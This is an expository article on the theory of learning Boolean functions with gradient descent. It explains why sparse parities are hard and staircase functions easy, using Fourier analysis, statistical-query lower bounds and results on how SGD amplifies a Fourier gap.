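# When gradient descent can find a function: sparse parities, staircase functions and hidden progress

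## Representing a function, identifying it and finding it by gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that most reduces the error on some examples. It can take impractically long to find the desired function, even when some choice of weights computes that function exactly and the examples rule out every alternative. Theorists of gradient-based learning try to determine for which functions this happens. Much of their work is on functions of bit strings, because there one can count the possibilities and calculate the gradients.

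Suppose each example is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or -1, and the label depends on only three of them, z₁, z₂ and z₃, whose positions are unknown. The label could be the product z₁z₂z₃ or the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, SGD can learn the staircase, but not the product, from a number of examples proportional to n. The staircase is easier to learn, even though it contains the product as its last term, because its terms introduce the unknown inputs one at a time. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjectured that learning the product takes roughly n² steps.

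An experiment in *The staircase property* by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) shows this gap. They trained the same five-layer network with the same settings on two functions of 30 input bits, only ten of which were relevant. One function was a ten-term staircase, and the other was the product of the ten relevant bits. The error on the staircase fell to nearly zero, but on the product the network never did better than a trivial guess, even though that product is the last term of the staircase.

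### Three questions about learning

Can the network represent the function at all? This concerns only whether suitable weights exist. Take hidden units of the common ReLU type, which output a weighted sum of their inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise, and write (a)₊ for that operation. The sum s = z₁ + z₂ + z₃ can be -3, -1, 1 or 3, and the product is then -1, +1, -1 or +1. The expression

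-1 + (s + 3)₊ - 2(s + 1)₊ + 2(s - 1)₊

takes exactly those values, so three hidden units and a constant are enough. The same trick gives the staircase with six. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, even trained networks with only k hidden units on products of k inputs, the smallest width that can represent them. SGD still succeeded on small problems, provided the batches held at least 16 examples.

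We can estimate how many examples are needed to identify the function by counting candidates. With n = 50, there are 19,600 ways to choose three positions. The product over a wrong set of positions matches the label on a random example half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 25 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is below one in a thousand. In general, a product of k inputs needs only about k log n examples. The staircase needs about as many, so the number of examples needed to identify each function does not explain the gap either.

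The remaining difficulty is the search. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, a hundred examples almost certainly determine the right set of positions, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, far too many to try one by one. How hard the search is depends on the algorithm. If the bits are rewritten as 0 and 1, every example becomes a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly once there are somewhat more than n examples. This works only if the labels are clean. If even a small share of them are flipped at random, researchers believe that every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k. SGD works from averages over examples rather than by Gaussian elimination. For learners that have access only to noisy averages, Barak and colleagues give a lower limit on the order of nᵏ queries, which the next section derives.

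The statement "this network cannot learn that function" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to representing the function, identifying it or finding it by gradient descent. The two functions above are both easy to represent and identify, and differ only in how hard they are for gradient descent to find.

### Parities as building blocks

A parity is the product of k of the n inputs, each of which is +1 or -1. It equals +1 when an even number of those k inputs are -1, and -1 when an odd number are. A parity is sparse when k is much smaller than n. S is the unknown set of relevant positions. Each subset of the n inputs gives one parity, so there are 2ⁿ parities, counting the empty product, which is always 1.

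Any two different parities are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly random. For example, the product of x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₄ is x₃x₄, because the shared inputs square to 1. The average of x₃x₄ is zero because each bit is independently +1 or -1 with equal chance. The same reasoning works for any pair of different subsets. So if a learner tries to find a parity of three inputs by guessing a set and checking how well its parity correlates with the labels, a guess with two of the three inputs right scores zero, the same as a guess with none right. The learner can't tell from the score whether a guess is close.

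The other consequence is more helpful. Because the parities are mutually uncorrelated and there are as many of them as there are input strings, every function f of n such bits is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ f̂(T) χ_T(x), where f̂(T) is the average of f(x) χ_T(x) over all inputs.

Here T runs over all subsets of the inputs, χ_T is the parity on T, and f̂(T) is the Fourier coefficient of f on T, which is the correlation between f and χ_T.

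O'Donnell (2021) works through the two-bit case in his textbook on Boolean functions. Here -1 stands for "true" and +1 for "false", so the AND of two bits is -1 when both are -1, and +1 otherwise. Each coefficient is the average of one column below.

| x₁, x₂ | f | f·x₁ | f·x₂ | f·x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| -1, +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| +1, -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
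| -1, -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | -1/2 |

Hence AND(x₁, x₂) = 1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 - x₁x₂/2. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, as they must for any function whose values are all +1 or -1. The two middle terms matter for learning because they show that AND correlates with each of its inputs separately. A learner could therefore find x₁ among fifty candidates by averaging label times input for each one and looking for averages that are not near zero. The parity x₁x₂ has its only nonzero coefficient on the pair, so all of these averages are near zero and the procedure cannot find either input.

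The opening example fits this pattern. The product z₁z₂z₃ has one nonzero coefficient, on all three inputs together. The staircase has three nonzero coefficients, including one on z₁ alone.

### Loss, gradient and online training

The network's output is N(x) and the target is f(x). A common loss on one example is half the squared error, ½(N(x) - f(x))². The gradient lists the loss's rate of change with respect to each weight. SGD averages the gradient over a batch of B examples, multiplies it by a small step size, and subtracts the result from the weights.

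Averaging instead over every possible input gives the population gradient. No one can compute it for large n, but each batch gives an estimate of it, with an error that shrinks like 1/√B. The learner must therefore average about 1/γ² examples before a component of size γ in the population gradient stands out from the noise. Spreading those examples over many small steps does not reduce the number needed, at least while the weights have barely moved. Over T steps, the component's contribution grows in proportion to T and the noise in proportion to √T, so a small component still needs many steps to exceed the noise.

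The target function enters this calculation in only one place. For a weight w, the population gradient of the squared loss is

average of N·∂N/∂w - average of f·∂N/∂w.

Only the second average involves the target. It measures how well the target correlates with ∂N/∂w, the rate at which the output changes with w. This average is the source of the gradient signal, which is the target-dependent part of the population gradient, measured relative to the sampling noise. Expanding both factors into parities turns the average into a sum, over all subsets T, of f̂(T) times the coefficient of ∂N/∂w on T. For a sparse parity, the sum has a single term, so the gradient depends on S only through the correlation between ∂N/∂w and the product of the k inputs in S. This correlation changes as the weights change, so the signal can be too weak to learn from at the start of training and become strong enough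 later.

Most of the theory assumes online training, in which every step uses fresh examples. The number of examples is the batch size times the number of steps, and the network cannot memorise a fixed training set because it never sees the same batch twice. A flat error curve therefore means that SGD has not found the function. Online training uses much more data than is needed to identify the function. In the main experiments of Barak and colleagues, with 10 to 30 inputs of which two to four mattered, a run could take up to 100,000 steps on problems that a few dozen examples identify. Training for longer also always requires more data, and Barak and colleagues note that this suits parities poorly, because learning them is limited by time rather than by data.

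### What training might decide

The volume hypothesis explains the outcome of training without reference to the gradient signal. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function it computes, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. The solution volume of a function is the probability that weights drawn at random, from some stated distribution, compute it. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the hypothesis is that among weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data occupy far more volume, so SGD is more likely to find them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that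 no single region has to be large, since many small ones can together hold most of the volume. Taken literally, the hypothesis implies that one could replace SGD with drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data, and the result would also generalise. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure Guess and Check. Tests of this implication have given different results for different network shapes and amounts of data.

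The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because "which solution does training reach?" can mean several things.

It can mean whether SGD finds a given function in the time allowed. The product and the staircase differ in this sense. Online training isolates this question because only one function has zero error over the full range of inputs, so all that remains is whether and when SGD finds it. Volume determines how many draws Guess and Check would need on average, but it does not by itself determine whether or when SGD finds the function, because SGD moves through weight space differently and can be much faster.

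It can also mean which function the network ends up with when several fit the data, as happens when the training set is finite. Twenty-five examples of 50 bits leave the labels of more than 10¹⁵ other inputs unconstrained, and a network large enough to memorise those 25 labels can fit them without computing the parity. When Barak and colleagues reused a limited set of examples, some networks first reached a function that fit every training example but got many new ones wrong, and their error on new examples fell much later. The volume hypothesis is mainly a claim about which of the functions that fit the data the network ends up with.

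Finally, it can mean which internal computation implements the function. The three-unit formula above computes z₁z₂z₃ by applying a zigzag function to the sum of the inputs. Another network could use eight hidden units, one for each pattern of the three bits. For example, the unit (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ - 2)₊ outputs 1 when all three bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. Flipping the signs of the inputs gives the other seven units, and the output layer assigns each pattern its correct label. The two networks agree on every input, so loss and accuracy can't distinguish them, and we have to look at the weights to tell which one SGD has built.

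## Why a parity leaves almost no trace in the gradient

With the squared loss, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with ∂N/∂w. When every label is +1 or -1, the same holds for any loss, with some other function in place of ∂N/∂w. Each coordinate of the gradient is an average over examples of some function G(x, y) of the input and the label. Since y takes only two values, we can split that function as

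G(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x),

where a(x) is half the sum of G(x, +1) and G(x, -1), and b(x) is half their difference. The average of a(x) is the same for every target, so only the average of y·b(x), the correlation between the label and b, depends on it. With the squared loss, b is simply -∂N/∂w.

The function b depends on the network, its current weights and the loss, but not on the target. If the target is the parity on S, its correlation with b is the Fourier coefficient b̂(S). To see how large this can be, write b as a weighted sum of parities, square it, and average over all inputs. Because different parities are uncorrelated, only the squared terms remain:

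mean of b² = Σ b̂(T)², summed over all subsets T.

This is Parseval's identity. It implies that no single function can correlate noticeably with many parities. If b has mean square 1, at most 100 parities can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with it, because the squared correlations sum to 1 and each of these parities contributes at least 0.01.

The subsets of size k are only some of the subsets in that sum, so their squared coefficients also add up to at most the mean square of b. Dividing by the number of such subsets, written (n choose k), gives the limit:

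average of b̂(S)² over all S of size k ≤ (mean of b²) / (n choose k).

Suppose n = 50, k = 3 and b has mean square 1. There are 19,600 subsets of size 3, so a typical signal (the root mean square over S) is at most 1/√19,600, or 1/140. On a single example, y·b(x) also has mean square 1, so its average over B examples has noise of about 1/√B. Shrinking the noise to the size of the signal takes about 19,600 examples, and making it a third of the signal takes nine times as many. Multiplying b by a constant doesn't help, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

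| Target | Candidates for S | Typical signal, at most | Examples until noise equals signal | Examples that identify S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 50, k = 3 | 19,600 | 1/140 | 19,600 | 25 |
| n = 100, k = 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1/4,200,000 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 54 |
| n = 30, any subset | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1/33,000 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 40 |

The last column extends the earlier count of surviving wrong candidates, with the same cutoff of one in a thousand. For n = 100 and k = 10, a machine processing a million examples per second would need 200 days just to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. The number of examples needed is about the same as the number of candidates, so measuring the gradient takes about as long as trying the candidates one by one.

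*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved this bound for the whole gradient vector and for any collection of mutually uncorrelated targets. For any fixed weights, the variance of the gradient over the choice of target is at most G² divided by the number of targets. Here G² bounds the mean squared length of the vector of derivatives ∂N/∂w, and it is the only part of the bound that depends on the architecture.

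A large enough network can still overcome the bound. Suppose it has 19,600 hidden units, each computing the parity of a different triple of the 50 inputs, and SGD adjusts only the output weights. The labels then have a correlation of 1 with the right unit and 0 with all the others, so the right unit is easy to identify. G² is now 19,600, which cancels the 19,600 possible targets in the bound. For n = 100 and k = 10, the same approach would need 1.7 × 10¹³ hidden units.

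Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on parities drawn at random from all 2ⁿ subsets. Each network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, more than enough to represent any of these parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

### From one gradient to a whole training run

The bound applies to one setting of the weights, and training changes the weights at every step. The argument that extends it to a whole run uses a type of learner defined in Kearns (1998), *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. This learner never sees an example. It submits a yes-or-no property of labelled examples together with a tolerance, and receives the probability that a random example has the property, accurate to within that tolerance. Each such request is called a statistical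 query. A gradient coordinate is also an average over examples, so gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients is a learner of this kind.

Kearns proved that, for uniformly random inputs, the true answer to any such query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² over the choice of a random parity. The split into a and b gives the same bound. If the property is always 0 or 1, b(x) is at most 1/2 in size, so its mean square is at most 1/4, and dividing by the number of parities, 2ⁿ, gives 1/2ⁿ⁺².

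Now suppose the learner receives, for every query, the average answer over all parities. These answers don't depend on S, so the queries don't either, even if the learner chooses each one based on earlier answers. Each answer is within the tolerance of the correct answer for nearly every parity, so after a modest number of queries most parities are still consistent with all the answers. A hypothesis that agrees with one of these parities is wrong about half the time on any other.

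With a tolerance of τ and a b of mean square at most 1, a query can distinguish at most 1/τ² candidate parities from the rest, by the same counting that gave 100 parities above. The learner therefore needs at least τ² · (n choose k) queries to cover all (n choose k) candidates. With τ = 0.1, that is only 196 queries for n = 50 and k = 3, but 1.7 × 10¹¹ for n = 100 and k = 10. For fixed τ and k, the number of queries grows like nᵏ, which is the lower bound that Barak and colleagues use. One step of gradient descent on a network with p weights counts as p queries.

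The limit concerns how long the learner must wait for the first detectable sign of S. The signal can then grow. Barak and colleagues attribute SGD's success on small parities to this growth, which starts from a Fourier gap between relevant and irrelevant inputs.

Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994), in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, showed that the same counting argument applies to every class of functions. If a class contains more than polynomially many nearly uncorrelated functions, learning it takes more than polynomially many queries. If it contains only polynomially many, some polynomial-time query algorithm can do at least slightly better than guessing. Small decision trees look much simpler than parities, but they are also hard for query algorithms, because a tree with n leaves can compute the parity of log₂ n inputs by testing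 them one after another. With 1,024 inputs, a tree with 1,024 leaves can compute the parity of any ten of them, and there are about 3 × 10²³ such parities, all mutually uncorrelated.

Everything so far relies on uniformly random inputs, because other input distributions can make parities correlate with one another. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, bounds the gradient's variance using how far a random target's values on two different inputs are from being independent, and how likely two random inputs are to coincide. Takhanov applies the bound to learning with errors, a problem that underlies recent standards for encryption against quantum computers. The label in this problem is a weighted sum of the inputs modulo a number q, plus a little noise, and the weights are the secret. With uniform inputs, the variance is at most about q^(1-n/2), up to factors for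 the regularity of the model and loss, or some 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ at the sizes used in practice. If the inputs take only the values from 0 to a-1, with a smaller than q, the bound rises to roughly q·a^(-n/2). This larger bound no longer rules out a useful signal, though it doesn't guarantee one. Recent attacks that train neural networks on this problem first preprocess the data into inputs of this more concentrated kind.

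### What single examples reveal

Gaussian elimination can still find S from clean labels, so parities are not hard for every algorithm. The unknowns in its equations are whether each input belongs to S. It adds equations together modulo 2 until only one unknown remains, and repeats this for each unknown. With n = 100, 110 random examples determine S more than 99.9% of the time. The gradient would need about 1.7 × 10¹³ examples for the signal from a typical ten-input parity to be as large as the noise.

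Elimination needs clean labels because it combines so many of them. To isolate one unknown among 100, it typically has to add about 50 of the original equations together. If noise flips 5% of the labels, a sum of 50 equations is correct only about 50.3% of the time. The same noise reduces every correlation by only a tenth, so it hardly affects a statistical query. Kearns introduced the query model to deal with such noise, and proved that any class learnable from statistical queries is also learnable from randomly mislabelled examples.

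SGD computes its steps from actual examples, so the query limit does not automatically apply to it. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that SGD can avoid the limit. For any distribution of target functions that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, they construct a polynomial-size network, with particular starting weights, on which SGD with one example per step does just as well. The starting weights do not depend on which function is the target.

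Abbe and Sandon's network works like a computer, with some weights serving as memory and fixed subnetworks carrying out the computation. The gradient from a single example stores that example by changing chosen weights. An example that the network already predicts correctly has no gradient, so the stored examples could become a biased sample. Abbe and Sandon solve this by adding random bits to the input, though parities don't require it. When trained on a parity, such a network can carry out Gaussian elimination.

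The construction no longer works if each step averages over many examples and a little noise perturbs the weights. For that case Abbe and Sandon bound the probability of predicting a label correctly by

1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + c)^(1/4).

Here m is the batch size, σ is the size of the noise, and J is the sum of the expected step lengths when the same training runs on random labels. c is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets. Two random k-input parities are either identical or uncorrelated, so c is 1/(n choose k). The bound is close to 1/2 when batches are large and there are many candidate parities. With a batch of one, the 1/m term makes the bound useless, as it must be if SGD on single examples can learn parities.

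For parities on arbitrary subsets, Abbe and Sandon show that full-gradient training of a polynomial-size network fails for large n even if it runs for nearly 2^(n/10) steps and the gradient noise has a variance of only 2^(-n/10). The contributions of different examples almost cancel in the full gradient, so even this little noise hides what remains. Gaussian elimination would still succeed if the labels contained that little noise.

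Batches in practice lie between one example and the full distribution. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that the power of SGD depends on the batch size b relative to the precision ρ of the gradients. The gradients lie between -1 and 1, and the computer rounds them to multiples of ρ. If b·ρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If b·ρ² exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the number of steps and weights, SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries. Between these two conditions, its power is unknown.

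The proof of the first part shows how to recover a single example from averages. Suppose each average is the fraction of 128 examples that have some property. The true value is a multiple of 1/128, so if the error is small enough, one can round to the exact count. The procedure first counts how many examples in a batch have a 1 as their first bit, and chooses 0 or 1 at random in proportion to the counts. It then takes a new batch, considers only the examples that begin with the chosen bit, and chooses the second bit in the same way. As the string grows, fewer examples match it. When exactly one does, one can read its other bits from the remaining averages. This produces a genuine random example, including its label, in a number of rounds roughly proportional to n.

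For a batch of 128, the condition requires a precision finer than 1/1,024, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is far more precise. So the query limit does not strictly cover SGD as people usually run it, although Abbe and colleagues point out that practitioners often train with only a few bits of precision. Networks with random starting weights have no built-in way to store and process examples, and SGD on them plausibly learns only from the averages, though no one has proved this in general.

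### Random targets and fixed targets

Another gap in the averaging bound is that it applies to a set S drawn at random, so any particular parity could still be easy for some network. If we know S, we can choose starting weights that already compute the parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the difficulty lies in the random choice of S, and mention that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, can solve the parity of all n inputs.

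If all starting weights in a fully connected layer are independent draws from the same distribution, renumbering the inputs makes no difference. By symmetry, SGD then has the same chance of success on every set of a given size, so a fixed S of size k is as hard as a random one of that size. The bound this gives is weaker when there are fewer such sets. For n = 50, it is strong at k = 25, where there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ sets, but weak at k = 48, where there are 1,225. At k = 50 there is only one set, and the bound allows a signal as large as 1. In practice, however, the parity of all inputs is no easier for gradient methods than parities of fewer inputs.

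Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that it is hard for at least one standard type of network. They consider one hidden layer of ReLU units with Gaussian starting weights. Training follows the exact population gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. The loss is linear: it is minus the correlation between the network's output and the parity, so a perfect network scores -1 and a network that outputs zero scores 0. A network with |S| + 1 hidden units can reach -1. But for any fixed S that is large enough relative to the logarithms of the network's width and the number of steps, the loss stays within exp(-|S|/18) of zero, except with a probability of at most

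(η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) · exp(-|S|/18),

where T is the number of steps, η the step size and σ the size of the noise. The constants are far from tight. For a run of 1,000 steps this probability is below 1 only if S has at least 125 inputs, whereas the networks of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already failed at around 30.

The proof starts from a single ReLU unit, shown here without a bias for simplicity. The derivative of its output with respect to its weights depends on whether w·x is positive, so the gradient is small if the parity barely correlates with that yes-or-no function. Shoshani and Shamir show that for Gaussian w the mean squared correlation is below 6·exp(-|S|/4). To compute it, they take two independent random inputs x and x′ and find the probability that both lie on the positive side of a random w. This probability depends only on the angle between the inputs, so they can expand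 it in powers of x·x′/n. Powers below |S| contain only products of fewer than |S| different coordinates. The parity is uncorrelated with all of these products, so the first |S| terms vanish, and the later terms are exponentially small.

This is also an average, but over weights instead of targets, so there are exceptions. If w has equal weights on the inputs in S and zeros elsewhere, the correlation can shrink as slowly as 1/√|S|. The proof must therefore show that training does not drift towards such weights. Shoshani and Shamir compare the actual run with an altered one in which every gradient shorter than exp(-|S|/18) is replaced by zero. The noise makes the two runs almost impossible to tell apart. The altered run is a random walk until it reaches a region with large gradients, and a random walk almost never reaches one.

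This comparison requires the weights to stay spread evenly in all directions, which is why the theorem needs the linear loss and Gaussian noise. With the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result only for a single ReLU unit. Such a unit cannot represent the parity, but when |S| is even and at least 4, some weights reduce the loss from 1 to at most 1 - 1/(8|S|²). Training fails to find even this small improvement. Whether a similar result holds for a whole hidden layer with the squared loss, or for SGD on sampled examples, is still open. They conjecture that parities are hard for both kinds of training on a very broad class of networks. That class cannot include every network, because Abbe and Sandon's construction is an exception, and a special activation function with specially chosen starting weights can also make a parity partly learnable.

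### Hard to descend without bad minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the loss, need not be the reason training fails on parities. The paper studies tree tensor networks, in which each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it by a function that is linear in each output separately. These networks can represent every parity, so by Kearns's theorem they can represent targets that gradient descent with noisy gradients cannot learn in polynomial time.

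Nevertheless, Furman and colleagues proved that, for every target the network can represent, a local minimum of the loss is a global minimum if its weights have the smallest norm of all weights that compute the same function. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps keeps the norm minimal in this sense if it is minimal at the start. Even without this condition, a path along which the loss never rises leads from any imperfect solution to a lower loss.

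Furman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead down. Their example is the parity of all n inputs, computed by a balanced tree in which each of the n/2 lowest nodes receives two inputs. When every weight is 1/2, each node ignores its inputs, and the network gives "odd" and "even" the same score of 1/2 on every example. To correlate with the parity at all, the output must depend on every input, so all n/2 lowest nodes and the top node have to change together. The gain is a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes, so within a small distance r of this point the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). For n = 64 and r = 0.1, if that distance is small enough for the bound to apply, this is 10⁻³³ times a constant that may itself depend on n. The loss is so flat near the saddle that gradient descent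 could take exponentially long to move away. Furman and colleagues have not shown that training from typical starting weights comes close to this point, so the saddle is still an unproven explanation for slow training on parities.

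## How SGD amplifies a sparse parity

The averaging bound limits how large the first sign of S in the gradient can be, but it leaves open whether an ordinary network has any such sign. Barak and colleagues showed that a single ReLU unit is enough. Suppose that n is odd and that the unit's n weights all equal 1, so it outputs (x₁ + ... + xₙ)₊. Suppose also that the loss is minus the label times the output, known as the correlation loss. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight on xᵢ is xᵢ if the sum is positive and zero if it is negative. The population gradient for that weight is therefore

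-(average of χ_S(x) · xᵢ · step(x)),

where step(x) is 1 when most inputs are +1 and 0 when most are -1.

If xᵢ is relevant, it appears twice in χ_S(x)·xᵢ and cancels, leaving the product of the other k - 1 relevant inputs. If xᵢ is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 inputs. Each gradient is therefore minus a Fourier coefficient of the step function. The order of this coefficient (the number of inputs in its parity) is k - 1 for a relevant input and k + 1 for an irrelevant one.

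The step function equals ½ + ½Maj(x), where the majority function Maj(x) is whichever of +1 and -1 is more common among the inputs. The constant ½ doesn't correlate with any product of inputs, so each gradient is minus half the corresponding coefficient of majority. According to O'Donnell, Titsworth first computed these coefficients in 1962, while working on systems for measuring distances in space, such as the distance from Earth to Venus.

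### Five inputs, two of them relevant

Take n = 5 and let the label be x₁x₂. The gradient for the weight on x₁ depends on the coefficient of majority on the single input x₂. Flipping x₂ changes the majority only when the other four inputs are tied, which happens in 6 of their 16 settings. In those settings the majority equals x₂, and in the others the contributions of x₂ = +1 and x₂ = -1 cancel. The coefficient is therefore 6/16, or 0.375.

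The gradient for the weight on x₃ depends on the coefficient on x₁x₂x₃. By the same reasoning, only the cases in which x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₅ are tied contribute. In those cases the majority equals x₁, so multiplying it by x₁x₂x₃ gives x₂x₃. Since x₂ and x₃ agree in two of the six ties and differ in the other four, this product is +1 twice and -1 four times. The coefficient is (2 - 4)/16, or -0.125.

Halving these numbers and reversing their signs gives a gradient of -0.1875 for each relevant weight and +0.0625 for each irrelevant one. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the weights on x₁ and x₂ grow and the other three shrink. The gradient therefore separates the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones, even though this unit cannot represent the parity.

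For larger n and even k, the coefficient of order k - 1 is (n - k)/(k - 1) times the size of the coefficient of order k + 1 and has the opposite sign. The following table gives the resulting gradients. On a single example, the gradient for one weight is +1 or -1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is ½. The last column gives the number of examples needed, based on this mean square, to reduce the noise to the size of the relevant gradient.

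| Target | Gradient size, relevant input | Gradient size, irrelevant input | Examples until noise equals relevant gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5, k = 2 | 0.19 | 0.063 | 14 |
| n = 51, k = 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 159 |
| n = 101, k = 2 | 0.040 | 0.00040 | 316 |
| n = 51, k = 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 381,000 |
| n = 101, k = 4 | 0.00040 | 0.000012 | 3,090,000 |

Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the number of examples needed for k = 2 and multiplies it by about eight for k = 4.

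### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues define a function as having a Fourier gap of γ at S if its coefficient on S with any one input removed is larger in size, by at least γ, than its coefficient on S with any one input added. If a learner estimates every gradient coordinate of a unit with this gap to within γ/2, the k largest estimates belong exactly to the inputs in S. For majority, they proved the gap is at least 0.03·(n - 1)^(-(k-1)/2) when k is even and n is at least 4k. Since the number of examples needed grows with 1/γ², about nᵏ⁻¹ log n examples are enough to find S.

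This looks better than the roughly nᵏ examples that the averaging bound implies. But that bound concerns one fixed gradient coordinate and a random target. A given input is relevant for only a fraction k/n of the targets. For those targets the squared gradient is on the order of n^(-(k-1)), so its average over all targets is on the order of n^(-k), as the bound requires. In the five-input example, x₁ belongs to four of the ten possible pairs, so the average squared gradient for its weight is

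(4 × 0.1875² + 6 × 0.0625²)/10 ≈ 0.016.

The limit is 0.05, which is the mean square (½) divided by the number of targets (10). The learner saves a factor of n because each example contributes to all n gradient coordinates, and k of those coordinates have a comparatively large signal for every target.

This derivation fails when k is odd. Flipping all the inputs flips the majority but leaves a product of an even number of inputs unchanged, so majority has no coefficients of even order. If k is odd, k - 1 and k + 1 are both even, so every gradient is zero. A bias, a constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum, can break the symmetry. Barak and colleagues found that some of their networks failed on odd k without a bias.

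The activation function also matters. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, which gives it high-order coefficients. The derivative of z² is 2z, a weighted sum of single inputs, so it has no correlation with products of two or more inputs. With one hidden layer of z² units, the gradient for a parity of three or more inputs is exactly zero. Adding a second hidden layer of z² units helps because the derivative for a first-layer weight then contains a factor from the layer above. Barak and colleagues trained networks with two z² units in the first hidden layer and one in the second on parities of up to four out of at most 30 inputs. All the runs succeeded within 20,000 steps.

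### From the gap to a trained network

After finding S in the gradient, the network must still learn the parity. Barak and colleagues proved that SGD can do this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their theorem requires k to be even, n to be odd and at least on the order of k⁴ log(nk/ε), and all hidden weights to start at +1 or -1. The hidden layer needs about 2ᵏ·k·log(k/ε) units, a number that does not depend on n. With batches on the order of nᵏ log(n/ε), SGD brings the expected hinge loss (1 minus the label times the output, or zero if that is negative) below ε in a number of steps that grows polynomially in n, with a power that does not depend on k.

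Starting weights of -1 do not affect the size of the gap. If we replace each input xᵢ by wᵢxᵢ, the unit computes a majority with all weights equal to 1, so only the signs of the coefficients change. The units also start in pairs with opposite output weights, so the network's output is zero at first, which makes the gradient of the hinge loss equal to that of the correlation loss.

Nearly all of the amplification happens in the first step. This step uses full weight decay, which multiplies the old weights by zero, so the new hidden weights are the negative gradient times the step size. With the step size from the proof, the relevant weights become 1/(2k) in size. The irrelevant weights are (k - 1)/(n - k) times that size, apart from sampling noise. For n = 101 and k = 4, the four relevant inputs contribute a sum whose possible values are 0.25 apart, while the other 97 inputs together typically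 add or subtract only about 0.04.

In some units, all k relevant weights now have the same positive value. Such a unit outputs (s/(2k) + b)₊, where s is the sum of the relevant inputs and b is the unit's bias. Combining k of these units with different biases gives a zigzag function of s that equals the parity, as in the formula for z₁z₂z₃. The width must grow like 2ᵏ because a random unit has the right signs on its k relevant weights with probability about 2⁻ᵏ. After the first step, SGD trains only the output weights. This problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima.

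The batch has to be larger than the nᵏ⁻¹ examples that suffice to find S because the proof keeps all the weights, including the irrelevant ones. Errors in n weights add up to about √n times a single error, so each gradient coordinate must be about √n times more precise, which takes n times as many examples.

The theorem covers only a small part of what works in practice. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained also learned from Gaussian and uniform starting weights, and from batches as small as one example. Extending the theorem to those starting weights would require lower bounds on the order k - 1 coefficients of weighted majorities, and few are known. Barak and colleagues computed the coefficients exactly for n = 15 and found that Gaussian and uniform weights gave gaps comparable to that of majority with non-negligible probability.

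When k is close to n, the distribution of the starting weights can determine whether a network learns the parity. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that a network with on the order of n⁴ ReLU units and starting weights of +1 and -1 can learn the parity of all n inputs in a single full-gradient step on its output weights. With Gaussian starting weights, noisy gradient descent on the same kind of network does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps, which agrees with the result of Shoshani and Shamir. The difference makes sense because, when all weights have size 1, the weighted sum determines how many inputs differ from their weights, and this count fixes the parity of all inputs up to a sign. Unequal weights make the count harder to recover from the sum. Abbe and colleagues proved that learning still works when Gaussian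 noise is added to the ±1 weights, as long as its standard deviation is at most on the order of 1/n. The failure with Gaussian weights concerns dense parities and does not carry over to small k, where Gaussian starting weights work in experiments. But it shows that a proof for sign weights is weak evidence about other starting weights.

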